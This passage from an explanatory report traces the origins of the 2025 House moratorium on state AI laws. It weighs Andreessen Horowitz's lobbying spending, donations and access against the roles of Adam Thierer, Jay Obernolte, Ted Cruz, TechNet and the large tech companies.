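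Adding the outside firms' fees to a16z's own total is another error, since it probably counts them twice. The Revolving Door Project gives $6.24 million for a16z's lobbying from 2023 to 2025 and then lists the payments to outside firms, which total about $1.76 million. The congressional offices that administer the Act tell companies with in-house lobbyists to include such payments in their own totals. If a16z followed that rule, the $6.24 million already includes the $1.76 million, and adding them to get $8 million overstates the spending. In the first quarter of 2026, the latest for which the Project gives figures, at least $385,000 of the firm's $660,000 would then have gone to outside lobbyists.

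Subtracting the sums for 2023 and 2024 from the three-year total leaves about $3.5 million for 2025, slightly more than the $3.1 million that Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reported for Anthropic. About $2 million of a16z's spending would have come after June, so the firm seems to have spent more on lobbying in the six months after the moratorium failed than in the six months before. This fits McCune's account of preparing for another attempt.

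Spending is a poor measure of influence, because a meeting with the right committee aide costs very little and a company can spend millions on a provision without changing anyone's mind. The 4 percent figure makes it implausible that a16z was paying for most of the technology industry's lobbying, but it doesn't rule out the anonymous lobbyist's claim that the firm asked for a ban and got one.

Federal totals also leave out most of what a16z spent fighting state bills. The Revolving Door Project lists $360,000 in a16z payments since 2025 to Axiom Advisors, a California lobbying firm. The firm's work included opposing SB 53, a bill on large AI developers, and AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems. The House text would have stopped California from enforcing most laws of this kind. The payments are good evidence of why a16z would have wanted the moratorium, but not of what it did in Washington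 to get it.

### Campaign money came later

The largest sums connected with a16z and AI policy are political donations, and most of them came too late to affect the Senate vote. Bloomberg Law reported the launch of Leading the Future, the $100 million political network that a16z helped to fund, on 25 August 2025, nearly eight weeks after the vote. The network includes a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The super PAC reports to the Federal Election Commission, and its election spending isn't lobbying under the Act.

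By the end of 2025, Andreessen and Horowitz had each given the network $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The Revolving Door Project later reported $50 million from the firm and $25 million from Andreessen personally. The higher figures probably include gifts from 2026, though the two sources may also divide the money differently between the firm and its founders. The donations came after a16z's push for the 2025 moratorium, so they don't show how hard it pushed.

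Andreessen did make one donation in the right period, giving $3 million in spring 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, as the Revolving Door Project also records. It may have helped the firm's standing with the White House, but Andreessen had already given millions to support Trump in 2024, before the moratorium was proposed. His firm also wanted things from the administration on crypto and defence, as well as on AI.

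## Did Andreessen Horowitz start the moratorium, or was it one backer among many?

The idea of a moratorium on AI laws is about a year older than the House provision, and it did not start with a16z. On 29 May 2024 Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold back new rules on AI. Obsolete traced the moratorium to that post, and an article in Tech Policy Press, a site about technology and democracy, also credited Thierer with proposing the idea first. The anonymous lobbyist's claim that the provision came from a16z can therefore only be about who persuaded House Republicans to take up the idea in spring 2025 and put it in the budget bill.

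### From Thierer's post to Guthrie's committee

Thierer's moratorium would have bound the federal government as well as the states. It would have blocked a new general AI regulator, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state and local laws that interfered with a national market. One of his models was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited state and local taxes on internet access and online commerce. He thought states should keep authority over some of their traditional areas, including education, insurance and law enforcement. He didn't say how many years the pause should last.

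Within a week, Thierer (2024) took the idea to Congress in testimony submitted to the Joint Economic Committee. That December, the bipartisan House task force on AI published its report. Jason Van Beek, the former Senate aide who was lobbying against the moratorium, told Obsolete that preemption may have begun to gain support with that report, because the task force floated it together with a strong federal standard. In the podcast *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), Thierer mainly complained that the task force had done too little about the patchwork of state laws. The task force seems to have raised preemption as an option without advocating it.

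On 3 April 2025, Thierer sent his moratorium proposal to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which published the House text five weeks later. A working group of the committee had asked for comments on privacy law and had mentioned the growing number of state AI laws in its questions. Thierer (2025) addressed his answer, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, to Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman. He would have preferred Congress to preempt state laws outright, but he doubted that it could agree on a federal framework, so he offered the moratorium as an alternative.

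Thierer wrote that a moratorium should at least stop states from regulating the most powerful models. He also wanted Congress to consider extending it to laws against AI discrimination, such as Colorado's. His proposal came closer to the scope of the House text than a16z's request to the White House did, since that request covered only the development of models. But he also quoted Perault's February post for a16z on what a patchwork of state laws would cost startups, so the firm's arguments reached the committee through him too.

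The House text differed from Thierer's proposal. It didn't restrict federal regulators, ran for ten years and blocked the enforcement of existing AI laws, whereas Thierer had written mainly about new ones. His funding isn't evidence of a16z's involvement. According to Obsolete, Google and Amazon fund part of R Street's work, and the institute doesn't publish a full list of donors. There is no sign that any donor asked for the proposal.

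### What the companies asked for in March 2025

a16z was one of several companies that asked the White House for preemption in their submissions on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted it alongside a national framework that would be "purely voluntary". Meta wanted the federal government to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", and Google wanted a single national framework for the most advanced models. Amazon complained about the patchwork without explicitly asking for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention preemption at all.

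The trade association TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, explicitly asked for a moratorium on state laws "related specifically to the development of frontier AI models", meaning the most capable ones. It wanted the moratorium to last only "until national standards are adopted". So the industry request closest in form to the House provision came from a group representing the large companies.

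None of the requests that Obsolete quoted went as far as the House text. Either someone asked for more in private, or the drafters went further on their own. The lobbyist's story depends on a private request, because a16z's written request was no blunter than anyone else's.

### Who wrote the House text

Guthrie gave the most direct evidence on 14 May, when he told a reporter that the language had originated with Jay Obernolte and members of the House AI task force, which Obernolte had co-chaired, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Guthrie was well placed to know, because the text was in his committee's bill. But he would naturally have credited a colleague rather than an investor, and a congressman can be said to originate text that a lobbyist suggested. His answer suggests looking for a16z's influence in Obernolte's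 office and among the committee staff, but nobody has publicly described any such contact between them and a16z.

The plan had also reached the Senate before the House committee published it. On 8 May, three days before the date on the House draft, Ted Cruz ended a hearing on AI by asking four technology executives whether they would support "a 10 year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I'm not sure what a 10 year learning period means", but liked the idea of one light federal approach. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, connected the question to an op-ed that Cruz had co-written the year before, and said that letting the federal government lead would help the industry grow.

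Cruz had combined Thierer's phrase with the ten-year term before the House text was public. When a reporter asked him a few days later about coordination with House Republicans, he said they were in "ongoing discussions". The ten-year term may have come from the budget process, since Congress usually estimates a budget bill's effects over ten years, but this is a guess. Altman's answer suggests he hadn't asked for a ban in those terms, though his lobbyists might have.

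Obernolte gave his account in February 2026, at a policy summit held by INCOMPAS, a trade association that had lobbied for the moratorium. He called the moratorium "a messaging amendment", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). He said its purpose was to start a conversation about which parts of AI regulation belong to the states. He had never expected it to get out of committee, he said, and was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House.

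The provision's main author said that its progress had astonished him, which supports half of the lobbyist's story, the claim that the provision was a "fluke". He didn't mention a16z in the remarks that Route Fifty reported.

Parts of Obernolte's account are hard to believe, however. The moratorium was in the committee's own draft from the start, and the majority voted 29 to 24 against a Democratic attempt to remove it. At the same session, Obernolte made a budgetary argument for the moratorium, which Inside Global Tech (2025) described as an attempt to address Byrd Rule problems. It would be strange to prepare for those problems if he expected the moratorium to fail at that session. By 2026 he was seeking support for a federal framework that would leave the states a role, so he had good reason to play down how serious the first attempt had been.

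### The campaign in May and June

After the House passed the bill, the large companies worked hard to keep the moratorium in it. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* summarised a Financial Times report of 18 June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. All four belonged to INCOMPAS, whose chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, lobbied openly for the proposal and called it "the right policy at the right time for American leadership". The companies declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to AppleInsider.

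Microsoft had not asked for preemption in March, but by late June its head of US government affairs, Fred Humphries, was warning in Bloomberg Government about "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". This is consistent with the lobbyist's claim that the large companies had wanted a ban all along and were afraid to ask, but equally consistent with Microsoft having had no strong view until a ban had passed the House and looked achievable.

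The US Chamber of Commerce was an early backer. Its senior vice president, Sean Heather, told a House hearing on 21 May that a "time out" was needed to discuss regulation at the federal level, IAPP reported. Thierer testified at the same hearing. On 30 June, the day before the Senate vote, Bradley (2025), the Chamber's chief policy officer, called for a "national learning period on AI". Thierer had once served on a Chamber commission on AI, so the shared wording is unsurprising. Perault had also used "learning period" for a16z in February, so we can't tell from the phrase alone who was following whom.

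The largest single reported expense for the campaign came from American Edge, an advocacy group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta. The group told the news outlet Punchbowl News that it was spending a seven-figure sum on television and online advertisements supporting the moratorium. Even the lowest seven-figure sum would have been more than a16z reported for all its federal lobbying that quarter. OpenAI was quieter, although its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, posted in favour of preemption on LinkedIn. Fortune (2025) later listed OpenAI and a16z as earlier supporters of the ten-year moratorium.

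The lobbyist also draws too sharp a contrast between Big Tech and a16z. Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board, so when he promoted the moratorium online in June, he was helping Meta as well as his own firm's investments. The firm also belongs to Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose other members include Google, Apple and Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). If people from Meta and a16z both pressed for a ban, an outsider would find it hard to tell which company's push came first.

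Several officials in the Trump administration publicly backed the moratorium. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, called it the "correct small government position". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was essential for staying ahead of America's adversaries. Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, saw "significant downsides" in a patchwork of state laws. All three spoke in June, after the House vote, and a spokesperson for Kratsios's office said the office had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill. Their statements are evidence that the administration supported the provision once it existed, but provide little evidence of where it came from.

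Even a Democratic governor, Jared Polis of Colorado, reportedly backed the idea of a moratorium, though he wanted a shorter one. Obernolte cited him in committee.

### How well the "fluke" account holds up

Obsolete's other anonymous source, the consultant, instead described a coordinated effort by several technology companies. The consultant said the companies wanted lawmakers in other states to wonder whether their own bills would survive, so that fewer would try to pass them. The plan could have worked even if the moratorium never became law, and in this respect it resembles Obernolte's "messaging amendment".

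The two sources could both be partly right. Several companies may have wanted preemption as a deterrent, while a16z asked for the most extreme version and got it. In that case, a16z would have shaped an effort that others had also started, which is much less than the lobbyist claimed. Neither source explained how they knew, and both were on the losing side of the House vote, so there is little reason to favor either.

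a16z could still have mattered more than its budget suggests. A trade association has to find a position that all its members can live with, and TechNet's narrow, temporary moratorium reads like one. A single firm doesn't have this problem. The firm also had a lobbyist who knew the House well: Collin McCune had spent more than a decade on Capitol Hill, and a16z's *Collin McCune* gives his last job there as deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee, where he advised House leaders. If committee staff wanted to know in April whether anyone in the industry would defend a complete ban, a16z was an obvious firm to call, and it might well have said yes while the larger companies hesitated.

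This case depends on private conversations that only the lobbyist has hinted at. In public, TechNet had asked for a moratorium and Thierer for a broad one. a16z had asked for neither, and the closest it came was Perault's favourable paragraph in February. McCune later doubted that the firm would have agreed with a ban on all state law.

Nearly everything known about the moratorium can be explained without a16z. Thierer supplied the idea and took it to the committee, Obernolte turned it into legislative text, and Cruz was already asking executives about a ten-year version before that text came out. The Chamber, INCOMPAS and American Edge had their own reasons to campaign for it. This makes it more likely that a16z played a modest role, though not by a huge margin, since lobbyists rarely leave public traces of their best work. An email from a16z to Obernolte's office with a draft attached would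 show that its role was larger.

### What a16z did in the later attempts

a16z's influence was much easier to see by February 2026, when Bloomberg Law described the firm as the "first outside call" for top officials on AI. According to the Revolving Door Project, a former White House official told Bloomberg that McCune had a veto over AI proposals.

Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*, gives more detail. It is a copy of the Bloomberg article that was translated into Chinese and back into English, so its exact wording is unreliable, but the events it describes are specific. A senior aide said McCune was the first person outside government to get a call when Republicans considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill in late 2025. He supported the plan and helped coordinate it with Sacks, Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House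 majority leader, but it also failed.

In December, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. According to the Revolving Door Project's summary of the Bloomberg article, a16z helped influence the order's contents. In the translated copy, a person close to the White House makes the stronger claim that the firm helped draft the order. The order also drew on a constitutional argument about interstate commerce that a16z had been promoting since September.

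McCune replied that Trump was the only person in the administration who had made AI policy. A White House spokesman said that Trump and his advisers listened to business leaders but served only the American people. Neither mentioned the previous spring's moratorium or denied that the calls took place.

This influence doesn't show that the firm started the moratorium in May 2025, though it probably had some of the same access then. The aides described officials who already had a plan and wanted a16z's opinion of it, and a firm in that position can shape or stop a proposal without having come up with it. The relationship may also have grown closer after the moratorium's defeat, as the firm prepared for another attempt.

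The same two reporters, Emily Birnbaum and Oma Seddiq, had covered the moratorium for Bloomberg in June 2025. In the 2026 article they used the defence bill as their main example of a16z's power, and attributed the earlier attempt in the tax bill to the technology industry's allies in Congress. If their sources had told them that a16z started the moratorium, that would have been an even better example. Its absence from the article is only modest evidence against the lobbyist's claim, because the reporters may have asked and found nobody willing to talk.

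The firm's later position is also narrower than the House text. In a post on who should regulate AI, a16z kept to its March 2025 proposal that states regulate harmful uses and Congress regulate model development. Under that division, states could pass some of the laws that the moratorium would have blocked. This makes it less likely that the firm designed the moratorium, though it could still have supported a bill that went further than it wanted.
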